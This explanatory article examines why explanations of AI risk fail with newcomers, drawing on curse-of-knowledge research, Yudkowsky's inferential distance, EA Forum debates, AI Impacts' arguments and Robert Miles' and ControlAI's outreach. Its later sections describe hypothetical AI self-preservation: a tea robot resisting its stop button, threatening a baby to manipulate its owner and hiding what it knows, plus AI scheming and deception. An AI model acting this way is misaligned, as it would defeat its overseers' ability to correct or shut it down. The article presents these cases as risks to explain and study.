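# The curse of knowledge in explaining AI risk to outsiders and the public

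## What are the curse of knowledge and inferential distance?

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty an informed person has in judging what a less informed person knows or will understand. The idea comes from psychology and economics. Inferential distance, an idea from a 2007 blog post, is the number of concepts and steps of reasoning between what a listener already accepts and the claim being explained. People who warn about AI risk use both ideas to explain why their arguments so often fail with newcomers.

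AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI escapes human control and causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Much of the debate about how to explain it takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is the online forum of the rationalist community, whose members write about how to reason well and, often, about AI. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Regular readers of either site share ideas that outsiders lack. An outsider here is anyone who has not read the AI safety literature, including lawmakers and many machine learning researchers as well as the public.

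### The earnings experiment

The curse of knowledge is people's inability to ignore their own extra information when they predict the judgments of others, even when ignoring it would earn them money. Robin Hogarth suggested the name, and *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) used it in this sense. Economists had usually assumed that people could ignore such information. In their models, a seller who knows a car's hidden defects also knows that the buyer cannot see them, and sets the price accordingly. A seller under the curse might lower the price for defects that no buyer would have noticed.

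Camerer and his co-authors wrote the bias as a weighted average:

E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = w · E(X|I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X|I₀)

X is the quantity that people are forecasting, such as a company's earnings. I₀ is the information an uninformed person has, and I₁ is that information plus something more. E(X|I₀) is the uninformed person's best forecast, and E(X|I₁) is the informed person's. The left-hand side is the informed person's estimate of the uninformed person's forecast. The weight w measures how strong the curse is, from w = 0, where the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely, as probability theory requires, to w = 1, where they act as if everyone knew what they know. Suppose, for example, that the uninformed expect a company to earn $3 a share and an insider knows it earned $4. If w is 0.5, the insider will guess that the uninformed expect $3.50.

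To measure w, the researchers gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Two months later, they showed the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings added, to two groups of nine students. These students traded assets that paid out the average prediction of the original 51, so they would have traded best by ignoring the actual earnings. They could not ignore them completely, and prices settled between the average prediction and the actual earnings. The data ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1.

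One of the company reports suggests how this happens. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. The company earned $3.66 a share in 1980. To a reader who doesn't know that result, the remark about the acquisition is one of many in the report. Someone who knows it sees the remark as the obvious clue and may assume that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back.

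The researchers also tested business students in Chicago who made the same guesses alone and earned a dollar for each close guess. Some of them learned the right answer after every guess. This feedback did not reduce the bias, but with only 13 people in that group and 19 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Market participants showed about half as much bias as people guessing alone, apparently in part because the less biased traders bid and offered more often. People explaining a subject have no such market to correct their assumptions about what their audience already knows.

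The students in the 1989 earnings task did not have to explain anything. Camerer and colleagues argued in their conclusion that the curse makes expertise seem more widely shared than it is, so experts find it harder to pass on their knowledge and see less need to. People have this extension of the result in mind when they apply the idea to teaching or public campaigns, but the experiment did not test it.

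### Tapped songs and a hidden violin

A better-known demonstration comes from Newton (1990), *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a Stanford doctoral thesis never published as a journal article. Newton asked some participants to choose a well-known song and tap its rhythm on a table, and others to name the song. According to Rae-Dupree (2007) in *The New York Times*, the tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time. Listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers heard the melody in their heads while tapping and could not imagine the taps without it. Heath and Heath (2006), in *The Curse of Knowledge*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, recommended using concrete language and stories to counter the curse.

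The study's gap of more than 47 percentage points is probably about as large as such a gap can get, because rhythm without pitch carries very little of a song. Tappers also couldn't give hints or respond to questions, as a person explaining an argument usually can. The 2.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often explanations succeed.

Newton's result also illustrates the illusion of transparency, which is the tendency to overestimate how clearly one's meaning comes across to others. It overlaps with the curse of knowledge, which concerns what the listener knows rather than how well the speaker's message came across. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022), native Mandarin speakers said things in Chinese to Americans and overestimated how much the Americans understood, even after learning that these listeners knew no Chinese. The listeners overestimated their own understanding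 too, so an audience may not realize it is lost and tell the speaker.

Researchers dispute how large the curse is in ordinary adults, and most of the dispute concerns a story about a violin. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one stood. The students then estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki doesn't know about the move, so the students' own knowledge of where the violin went should not affect their estimates. Yet students who knew it was in the red container gave that container a 34% chance on average, against 23% among students who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere. When students knew the violin was in a purple container, a less plausible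 place for Vicki to look, Birch and Bloom found no significant bias. They concluded that knowledge misleads adults when the other person might plausibly act as if they shared it.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven more times, with a total of 3,074 people. Cohen's *d*, a standard measure for comparing such results, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It was 0.47 when calculated from Birch and Bloom's figures and 0.20 across the seven new experiments. With about 50 people per group, the original study would have had roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt considered their result a failure to replicate and suggested that the bias may be too small to matter much when people reason about each other in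 real life.

They also found reason to doubt that the task measures the curse at all. In one experiment, people who knew the violin was in the purple container still gave the red one 31%. People who read that Denise had rearranged the containers, but not that the violin had moved, gave it 29%. Neither group had private knowledge pointing to red, yet both figures are well above the 22% from people who knew the violin had moved but not where.

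Later work has left the estimate low but above zero. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the bias again across three experiments with about 1,300 participants. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’*, a Stanford student project with 374 participants, found a difference of 3.5 percentage points that could have been due to chance. Abutto then pooled four studies, including the original, and found a difference of about 5 points, with a plausible range from 1 to 8. The pooled figure is rough because one of the four results was reconstructed from incomplete data.

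The measured bias ranges from 5 points in the violin task to 47 points for tapped songs, but the tasks differ too much for an average to mean anything. Keeping track of one fact that Vicki lacks is easy enough that most adults mostly manage it. Setting aside the concepts through which one understands a whole subject is presumably harder, but neither the violin studies nor the tapping study can show how much harder.

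### Yudkowsky's post on inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was among the first people to write at length about AI risk, approached the problem by looking at the argument being explained. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the post that popularised the term "inferential distance", begins with human prehistory. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, with no writing, and everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge, so hardly anyone was more than one step of inference away from anyone else. A person who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink.

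Yudkowsky argues that in such a band, a person who made a claim with no visible support was a liar or an idiot, and so was a person who failed to see something obvious. He thinks people still have these expectations, even though some conclusions now rest on a hundred steps of specialist reasoning. When an expert states such a conclusion, the listener hears nonsense asserted with strange confidence, and the expert thinks the listener is too dim or too stubborn to follow a simple point.

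His main example is a biologist defending evolution. If the biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, the physicist will find the argument strong, having learned from the history of physics how much simplicity matters. To people without that training, it sounds like a mildly interesting remark, and a biologist who treats it as decisive looks arrogant. They lack a belief about what makes any explanation good, and the biologist may never have realized that this belief needed explaining. LessWrong's wiki uses the same subject to define inferential distance: before presenting any evidence for evolution to someone with no background in science, one might have to explain what counts as evidence and why some kinds are worth more than others.

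Yudkowsky advises explainers to start further back. When an explanation fails, he writes, the explainer has usually gone back one step when two or more were needed. A clear argument starts from something the audience already accepts and supports each new statement with earlier ones. He warns that "if you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself." He adds that explainers should not show more confidence in a point than they have so far given the audience reason to have.

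Yudkowsky warns that an explainer who sees the gap should not tell the audience that the argument depends on background they lack, because they will find this condescending. The explainer has to supply that background without pointing out that the audience lacks it.

The evolutionary story is a conjecture. Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support it and cites no fieldwork on how evenly knowledge is spread in hunter-gatherer bands. The practical advice doesn't depend on it, since people may underestimate these gaps for other reasons.

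Readers of the post raised two objections that go beyond its account of prehistory. One argued that listeners have good reason to reject a claim until someone has laid out all the steps, because a person who accepts distant conclusions on trust has no way to tell a real expert from a fraud. On this view, the burden falls on the explainer. Another reader questioned the biologist example. A creationist may understand the appeal to simplicity and reply that "God did it" is simpler. That listener has followed every step and disagrees, so starting the explanation further back will not necessarily help.

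### The gap and the misjudgment of it

Writers on AI risk often conflate inferential distance, which is a gap between two people, with the curse of knowledge, which is the explainer's misjudgment of that gap. The two are separate in the 1989 model, where the gap corresponds to the difference between the informed and uninformed forecasts, and w is the share of that difference that the informed person fails to allow for. Reducing w to zero would let the informed person judge the other's ignorance accurately but would not reduce that ignorance.

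Suppose an argument has six steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the explainer expects 95% of listeners to follow each step. The explainer then expects about 74% of the audience to reach the conclusion (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74). If only 80% actually follow each step, about 26% reach it. The explainer's estimate was off by 15 percentage points at each step and by about 47 at the end.

An explainer without the curse would correctly expect 26% of the audience to reach the conclusion. That expectation wouldn't change the result by itself, but it may lead the explainer to improve the explanation. If they cut the argument to three steps, with the same 80% following each one, about 51% of listeners would reach the end. If they kept all six steps but taught each well enough that 95% actually followed it, 74% would. Both changes take work, and an explainer who believes that 74% are already following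 has little reason to do it.

The same arithmetic applies to the violin dispute, since a small error repeated over several steps grows. An explainer who expects 85% of listeners to follow each step, when the truth is 80%, will predict that about 38% reach the end when 26% do. This calculation assumes that every step loses the same share of the remaining listeners. In practice, someone who followed the first three steps is probably more likely than others to follow the fourth, in which case more than 26% would finish. The calculation also counts only whether people follow the argument, not whether they accept it, so the creationist who understands the biologist perfectly would count as reaching the end.

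## Where do explanations of AI risk lose a newcomer?

A newcomer can stop following an explanation of AI risk when it uses an unfamiliar word, skips a step, or depends on background the newcomer never had reason to learn. Unfamiliar words are the easiest of these problems to notice, but replacing them with plain English often exposes the other two.

### Jargon and plain English

People on the EA Forum disagree about how much of their own vocabulary to use. In one long exchange, a defender of the rationalist style recommended that effective altruists routinely use terms such as "inferential distance", "crux" (a point on which a disagreement turns) and the language of probability. A critic reworded one of the defender's sentences, which began "On my model of EA and of the larger world" and called a set of discussion habits one of the best ways for effective altruists to do more good. In the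 critic's version, the habits would "probably improve the effectiveness of EA". The defender replied that this was a much weaker claim. The new wording also dropped the signal that the opinion rested on background beliefs, which readers could ask about.

The critic thought readability was worth a small loss of precision. Talking to an expert in nuclear policy about "inferential distances", and linking to LessWrong posts, would make the point harder for the expert to understand. The critic did accept some coined terms. "Typical mind fallacy", the mistake of assuming that other people think the way you do, is clear enough the first time you hear it, but people have to read a blog post to understand "inferential gap".

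The defender was mostly thinking of EA Forum readers and the critic of everyone else, so they disagreed less than it seemed. The critic has the better case when the audience is outsiders, because the defender's own rule was that people should use jargon only if they can explain it on request, and an outsider listening to a talk may never ask.

Familiar words with special meanings may cause more confusion than obvious jargon, because listeners don't know they have missed anything. Most people who say they are "90% confident" mean that they are fairly sure, while regulars on these forums mean that they expect to be right nine times out of ten. "Existential risk" sounds like another name for extinction, but the usual definitions also include a permanent collapse of civilization and a permanent dystopia. Forum writers sometimes use the term to mean extinction alone, in which case "extinction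 risk" would be clearer and more exact.

Removing jargon can also make a claim sound stranger. Another EA Forum commenter gave the example of saying that an AI system "may pursue some goal that we don't want", with catastrophic results. A listener could take this as a worry about AI copying human biases. The jargon-free version, "an AI system may deliberately kill all the humans", wouldn't be misread that way, but it sounds much odder.

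The other person in that exchange preferred to tell newcomers that AI might be hard to control, so some experts think it could be really dangerous. The first commenter objected that this would also describe a chess-playing robot that mistakes a child's finger for a piece and breaks it. The other person replied with the example of a student who comes to one event at MIT, never returns, and ends up making strategy decisions at Google DeepMind. If the student had heard only that AI might kill everyone, they would picture walking robots and remember the speaker as unreasonable. The milder sentence would give them a true starting point that someone else could build on later.

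By the end, both preferred explaining the risk accurately, in language and examples the listener already understands, to simply trying to sound less weird. The chess robot is still a serious objection to the milder sentence. A speaker may count a listener as persuaded once they agree that AI could be "really dangerous", even though the listener has not yet considered whether it could cause human extinction. But a listener who hears only the extinction claim has no reason to believe it. Both listeners need the steps between the two claims.

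### The four-line argument

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) contains short summaries by Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the main arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The first summary, which they call "competent non-aligned agents", has four lines, which amount to this:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
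2. People won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare and values.
3. The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AIs will therefore mostly control the future and steer it in ways that are bad for people.

"Non-aligned" refers to alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The other words are easy, but each line still requires a lot from the reader.

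To accept the first line, a reader has to know what an agent is and why anyone would build one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a longer version by Grace, Young and Josh Hart, defines a goal-directed system as one that systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. People qualify, even though their preferences are often inconsistent. The paper gives three reasons to expect such systems: some will be worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system that pursues goals weakly may come to pursue them more strongly. Specialists also find the concept hard to pin down. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* warns that economic pressure might favor one kind of goal-directedness while the danger comes from another. Horses, for example, have their own aims and are useful to people,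 but they don't pursue any single aim at all costs.

Many newcomers will respond to the second line by asking why the makers can't just program the AI to be good. One answer is that nobody has a full description of what even one person values. Another is that developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it, so it may end up with a different goal from the one they had in mind. Harmful goals that are useful for a time are easy to find. An AI that cared only about raising a company's revenue might serve the company well for years before its growing power hurt everyone else. An AI with a slightly wrong goal will still sound like a nuisance unless the reader also knows about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

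The third line moves from competence to power with the words "and so", but most people know someone brilliant who has no power. Grace, Young and Hart describe two ways competence could lead to power. An AI might design powerful technologies, or improve itself very quickly, and destroy humanity because people stood in the way of its goals. Or AIs might gradually accumulate money and influence because they were better at getting them. Grace, Young and Hart admit they don't know why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh every other advantage. They add that AIs would be competing with people who have AI tools, and that some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, leave little or no room to outperform a person who does them well.

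The fourth line may puzzle a reader who thinks that an AI could hardly govern worse than politicians do, or who sees no reason for it to harm people who leave it alone. The line leaves out the idea that an AI could kill people without hating them. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that human bodies consist of useful resources and that people depend on many more, all of which an AI might put to other uses. A reader who follows this may still raise an objection that AI Impacts lists, which is that corporations are more capable than any individual and don't share everyone's goals, yet have not caused a catastrophe.

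The longer version also describes only what would happen by default, if nobody takes special action to reduce the risk. The four-line version omits this condition and predicts that people won't solve the problem. So a newcomer who asks whether the companies will fix it is asking a question that the longer version isn't meant to answer.

The paper gives eight supporting reasons for the first three lines. Several are alternatives, so a reader can reject one and still reach the conclusion, and the losses don't multiply as they did in the earlier six-step example. But even a reader who understands all eight may not be convinced, and the paper itself calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight". Someone who stops at the third line may have found a gap that specialists also see, in which case a clearer explanation would only make the gap more obvious to them.

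Specialists also confuse one another. In *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, Nicholas Kross (2023) told AI safety researchers that any step they skip "will confuse somebody". Biologists can refer someone who doubts evolution to a textbook, but Kross argued that AI safety researchers don't agree on enough to have an equivalent, so they should write out every step, even when it feels condescending. Three days after publishing the post, Kross added a note admitting that it had several problems with clarity.

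### Simpler words for the same ideas

*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a 2024 LessWrong post ("Yud" is Yudkowsky), argues that people often simplify an argument's sentences without rethinking what information the reader needs. The post draws on its author's instinct and conversations with people outside the community, and does not test any of its proposed rewrites.

Some explanations lose newcomers because they don't adapt the concepts. One example is Grace and Young's "powerful black boxes" summary, which had done worse than average when someone tested the arguments. Its second line states that developers create AI by repeatedly modifying random systems toward desired behaviors, and therefore don't understand the mechanisms the systems end up using. The post's author expected most readers to understand each word but not the sentence as a whole. The sentence reminds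 people of an idea they already have, much as the tapped rhythm in Newton's experiment made sense only to someone who could already hear the tune.

The author's rewrite was meant to be easier to understand, but its explanation of machine learning still contained jargon. It begins with the point that people have mostly built technology by understanding how it works. With machine learning, a computer learns to produce certain desired outputs, but nobody tells it how, and people often have no idea why it behaves as it does. The computer could therefore behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways, and if it is powerful, the results could be catastrophic. The author also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a version, and Claude wrote that developers keep "tweaking random systems until they do what we want". One commenter preferred Claude's wording because "output" is a programming term that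 the average person may not understand in this context.

The rewrite is easier to follow than the original, which also makes objections to it easier to see. AI Impacts notes that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding how they work. Bakers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. A newcomer who understands the rewrite may think of this objection at once.

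Another fault is failing to filter information. A friend of the author made a poster for Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The poster contrasted a narrow AI, which learns chess by playing it, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. It showed the AGI inventing a chess AI and using it as a tool. The author's partner said this made it look as if an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. An AGI could do that, but that ability doesn't define it. *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, the EA Forum copy of the post, describes a replacement that shows separate AIs for chess, chemistry and coding beside one AGI doing several tasks, though the author didn't think this version was very good either.

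The last fault is wording that no person would use. One short version of the argument that AI could dominate people as people dominate other animals described an orangutan using a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, followed by the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The author's revision uses chimpanzees instead. They are stronger and more agile than people, but people are more intelligent and therefore more powerful, and can destroy chimpanzees' habitats or put them in zoos. The revision ends with the question of whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

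Commenters disagreed about whether this was an improvement. One preferred the original question because it leads more directly to the thought that people may be inventing something far more powerful than themselves. Another predicted that people unused to thought experiments would call it silly, since orangutans cannot invent humans. A third agreed with that objection and thought that human evolution provides almost no evidence about what AI will do, because companies design and train AI, whereas no ape designed humans. If that is right, the analogy is a bad argument in any wording, including the more likable chimpanzee version.

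Simplifying can also introduce mistakes. A LessWrong critic objected to an introductory argument that countless different AIs could all perform well in training, so nobody could know which one the developers would get. The critic thought the argument was wrong as stated because it ignored inductive bias, the tendency of training methods to favor some of these AIs over others. A more sophisticated version might work, but it would be harder to explain to a newcomer.

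Another commenter, a drama teacher and trivia host, doubted that the rewrites would reach many people. The commenter guessed that about 10 of the roughly 100 people they meet regularly would understand the examples with 20 seconds of attention. That low number is probably due as much to limited attention as to difficulty understanding. At a typical 240 words a minute, a person reads 80 words in 20 seconds, and the author's rewrite of the "black boxes" argument has about 100. Another participant thought that 10% might be enough if those people had unusual influence.

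The post recommends imagining how a reader would summarize the explanation if it had worked. But this check requires the writer to imagine the reader, which the curse of knowledge makes hard. The author learned what was wrong with the poster by showing it to someone.

### Starting from what the listener believes

Even a complete and well-worded argument can start too far from what a listener already believes. In *Why is it so hard to convince people of EA?*, a conservationist who often defends effective altruism at dinners and parties complains that other effective altruists bring up "paperclip maximizers" unprompted. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything it can reach, including people, into them. The author thinks some people who mention it have forgotten the steps that led them to take it seriously (an example of the curse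 of knowledge), while others enjoy sounding strange.

The author finds it easier to persuade people who have never heard of effective altruism than people who arrive asking whether ChatGPT will become "an immortal malevolent dictator". The author thinks the second group heard the strange conclusions before anyone had explained the reasoning to them. One commenter rejected much of this diagnosis, arguing that many critics understand the case but doubt its assumptions, and that effective altruists treat their reasonable questions as ignorance. Both accounts would explain why people who know more about the movement are more hostile to it, so the author's dinner conversations can't show which is right. Another commenter reported that in China, AI seems to be a safer topic with newcomers than factory farming, which the author had listed among the safe ones. How close a claim is to a newcomer's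 existing beliefs evidently depends on the audience.

One newcomer to effective altruism recalled first reading about paperclip maximizers and "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it suddenly became far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The newcomer dismissed AI risk as "stupid" without weighing the arguments. A blog post later changed the newcomer's mind. It left out runaway self-improvement and advanced nanotechnology and argued from an AI's speed, memory and ability to plan. It concluded more modestly that the risk deserves serious attention, but it still described the danger of an AI acting against human interests.

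A commenter on the "Simple English" post went further, suggesting that instead of explaining self-improving AI, campaigners could warn that AI will help the powerful exploit everyone else. A dictator today has to keep subordinates happy enough not to rebel, and those subordinates have to do the same for the people below them. With AI servants, the dictator could ignore them all. The commenter expected a self-improving AI to depose the dictator, but asked why anyone needed to convince the public of that if fear of dictatorship would produce the same policies.

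The dictator story replaces the original claim. Its AI does what its owner wants, so someone has solved the alignment problem, at least for that owner, whereas in the original argument nobody has. The two dangers also call for different responses. Research that makes AI more obedient would reduce the risk of losing control of it but could make a dictator more secure. A person worried mainly about dictators might want democratic governments to build powerful AI first, while a person worried about losing control might want nobody to build it. Both might support some of the same limits on AI companies, but a campaign that won people over by warning about dictators could lose them once the two concerns led to different policies. AI Impacts lists a similar concern as a separate argument, in which AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would consider catastrophic. That may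 well be a good argument, but it doesn't explain to a newcomer why an AI might escape control.

Supporters who came for the original claim may notice when it changes. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest*, an attendee at a 2026 demonstration described speakers who criticized monopolies, companies' duties to shareholders and the use of nuclear reactors to power data centers. The attendee felt the event had become a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and did not want to support it.

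## How do explainers try to close the gap?

Robert Miles explains AI safety on YouTube, and the campaign group ControlAI explains it to UK lawmakers in private meetings. Miles's viewers choose to watch and can pause or rewind. ControlAI usually gets one 45-minute meeting with a lawmaker who knows little about AI and may later have to defend the group's message in public.

### Robert Miles's videos

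Miles left a PhD in AI to explain the subject. He started on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and later set up his own. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), a podcast interview, he said his channel was for the general public. For people with a technical background, he recorded a weekly research newsletter as a podcast, so he didn't have to serve both groups at once.

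Rob Miles thinks people overestimate how much an explainer has to simplify. In another interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), the host was astonished that some of Miles's technical videos had close to a million views. Miles replied that the subject is interesting enough to attract people without much help. Donations and a grant also let him make detailed videos without chasing views. He told Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025) that simplifying never requires saying anything false.

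Miles attributes much of his skill to practice. He used to spend a lot of time answering technical questions on Reddit, which showed him where people got bored or lost and which questions he should answer before anyone asked. In the 1989 earnings experiment, feedback did not make people better at ignoring what they knew. Miles had an easier task because he could learn directly from his readers' questions what they were missing.

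In both 2021 interviews, he explained the difference between narrow and general AI, and the idea of an agent, before he described an AI that resists people. His simplest example of an agent is a thermostat, which has the goal of keeping a room at a set temperature. If you make the room too warm, it turns on the air conditioning, so in a sense it fights you. A listener who has thought about the thermostat can picture a machine opposing people without hating them. AI Impacts' four-line argument doesn't include this idea.

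Miles often hears that AI risk sounds like science fiction. He agrees that most science fiction predictions don't come true, but replies that every significant prediction that came true sounded like science fiction beforehand. This removes a bad reason for dismissing AI risk, but it isn't an argument that the risk is real.

### The robot and the stop button

Many newcomers assume that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Miles addressed this in a Computerphile video, *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017). He imagines a robot with general intelligence whose only goal is to make its owner a cup of tea. The owner has fitted it with an off button. On its way to the kitchen, the robot is about to crush a baby, because nobody told it to care about babies. The owner runs to press the button, and the robot fights back because it has worked out that there will be no tea if it is off,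 not because it is afraid of dying.

An obvious fix, rewarding the robot when someone presses the button, doesn't work. Suppose the robot scores 10 points for making tea and is 95% sure of succeeding, so its expected score is 9.5. If a press is worth 9 points, the robot still does better by resisting. If a press is worth 10, it does better by pressing the button itself as soon as the owner turns it on, so it never makes any tea.

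The next suggestion is to put the button where only the owner can reach it, but the robot can still influence the owner. If it prefers making tea, it will be careful around the baby only while the owner can switch it off. If it prefers being switched off, it may threaten the baby to get the owner to press the button. Mohan retells the story with a cleaning robot in *The Stop Button Paradox* and notes that the owner can no longer work out the robot's real motives from its behavior.

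According to Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a machine-written summary of the video, Miles says that even if the owner keeps the button secret, a general AI will learn enough about people to guess that they have some way of turning it off, and will then hide that it has guessed.

Some people would rather give the system a rule for each danger, starting with a rule about babies. Miles told Clearer Thinking that a system with rules protecting the 20 things you care about most could still sacrifice the 21st to achieve its goal.

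By this point the listener has encountered the idea of instrumental convergence without hearing the term, since a robot with almost any other goal would also need to stay on. Each step answers an objection the listener has probably just thought of, so they have a reason to want the next one. If they ask why existing programs don't behave like this, Miles answers that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, has information only about Go, and unplugging it isn't a move in Go.

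The owner needs a robot that lets people correct it even when the correction will stop it from reaching its goal. Researchers call this property corrigibility, a word Miles suggested. He told Byford that one promising approach is to leave an AI unsure of its goal and have it learn from people's actions what they want. The robot would then treat a press of the button as evidence that it was doing something wrong. In a follow-up video, which Summify also summarized, he warned that the robot might still ignore the button if it became too confident that it knew what people wanted.

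The explanation doesn't convince everyone. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a discussion on the Boing Boing forum, one viewer called the cases oversimplified and thought that simple exceptions would solve them. Another replied that making tea was obviously a stand-in for a more complex and useful task. By 2021, Miles no longer liked the example and had switched to an AI that maximizes the money in a company's bank account. Newcomers need an example to picture the problem, but Miles told Clearer Thinking that any specific example sounds silly and that a real AI probably wouldn't do the particular thing he describes.

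A more serious objection is that the example assumes a robot that always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. Miles admits that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like this, and defends it as a simplification that researchers often rely on. A newcomer who has used a chatbot may reasonably ask whether the chatbot has a single goal like making tea, and none of the steps about the button answers that question.

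### AISafety.info

People who make videos can answer only the questions they expect. In 2021 Miles described a bot called Stampy, which collected questions from his YouTube comments and posted them in a chat group of about a hundred supporters. The supporters discussed each question and wrote an answer, which the bot posted on YouTube once enough of them had approved. Votes from people whose own answers had done well counted for more. Miles no longer had to guess what confused his viewers, though he heard only from those who commented.

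He also started AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that specialists and volunteers write together. Its answer to *Why can't we just turn the AI off* covers the same problem as the tea robot in a few paragraphs. The main example is a parent who doesn't care about their own life but would still resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect their child. An AI with a goal would have a similar reason to avoid shutdown. The answer also says that researchers don't yet know how to make a goal-directed AI accept correction, even in simple cases, although according to a footnote, some current chatbots arguably do accept it.

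Readers can open other answers from the page. The team's working document for the answer links to explanations of instrumental convergence and corrigibility, and to a page on why developers can't build an AI that shuts itself off after a set time. It also lists other ways of asking the question, such as "Can't we just stop a misbehaving AI?" Readers can decide how much background to read, so explainers don't have to tell them that they lack it, which Yudkowsky warned against doing.

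Linking a term to its definition works only when readers know they don't understand the term. Someone who has never heard of corrigibility will probably open the link, but someone who thinks an AI's "goal" must be a conscious wish may see no reason to.

### What viewers learn

Miles has a large audience. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that people had watched his channel for about 32 million minutes. Miles replied that the true figure was about 46 million, and that his Computerphile videos added roughly 97 million more.

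Nobody seems to have tested what those viewers learned. Abramovitch and Chen scored how well each channel gets its message across, but they based the scores on their own judgment and used the average Miles video as the standard. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to their post, objects that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

Abramovitch also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But people who can name a favorite AI safety YouTuber aren't typical newcomers, and the group probably didn't include viewers who got lost after two minutes.

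Miles now spends less time on technical ideas. He told Shapira in 2025 that the outcome had come to depend more on what people do, so he was planning more videos about common bad arguments. He also doubts that comparing estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is a good way to discuss the risk. If a skyscraper's engineers disagreed over whether it had an 80% or a 3% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, he says, nobody would think 3% was low enough to start building. The skyscraper analogy lets newcomers judge AI risk by a standard they already hold, though they still need a reason to think the chance is anywhere near 3%.

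### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI also compares AI with buildings, bridges and other things that engineers have to prove safe. The group wants governments to ban superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK lawmakers, described her first meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). Just over a third of the lawmakers were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

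She found that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than occasionally ask ChatGPT for help with something like a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had time to read about AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. Many lawmakers were glad to have a chance to ask "silly questions".

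García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky on inferential distance and advises briefers to assume no prior knowledge and replace buzzwords such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. García Martínez also recommends explaining how developers make AI before mentioning scheming, which is when an AI secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Without this background, people tend to assume a scheming AI must be conscious or evil. Lawmakers were very surprised to hear that nobody programs AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

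Before any of this, ControlAI's García Martínez hands the lawmaker the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", with its list of signatories. She points out the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then says that she was also surprised to see their names and wondered what was worrying them, which leads into the explanation. If a briefer opens by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker will ask how, and the briefer has to defend a shocking claim before explaining anything.

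García Martínez appeals to expert opinion mainly to get lawmakers to listen. That appeal did worst in a poll that compared arguments for AI risk, but a lawmaker holding the list may react differently from someone reading a summary in a survey. Some lawmakers suspect that AI companies are exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they believe what they say, though they could still be wrong.

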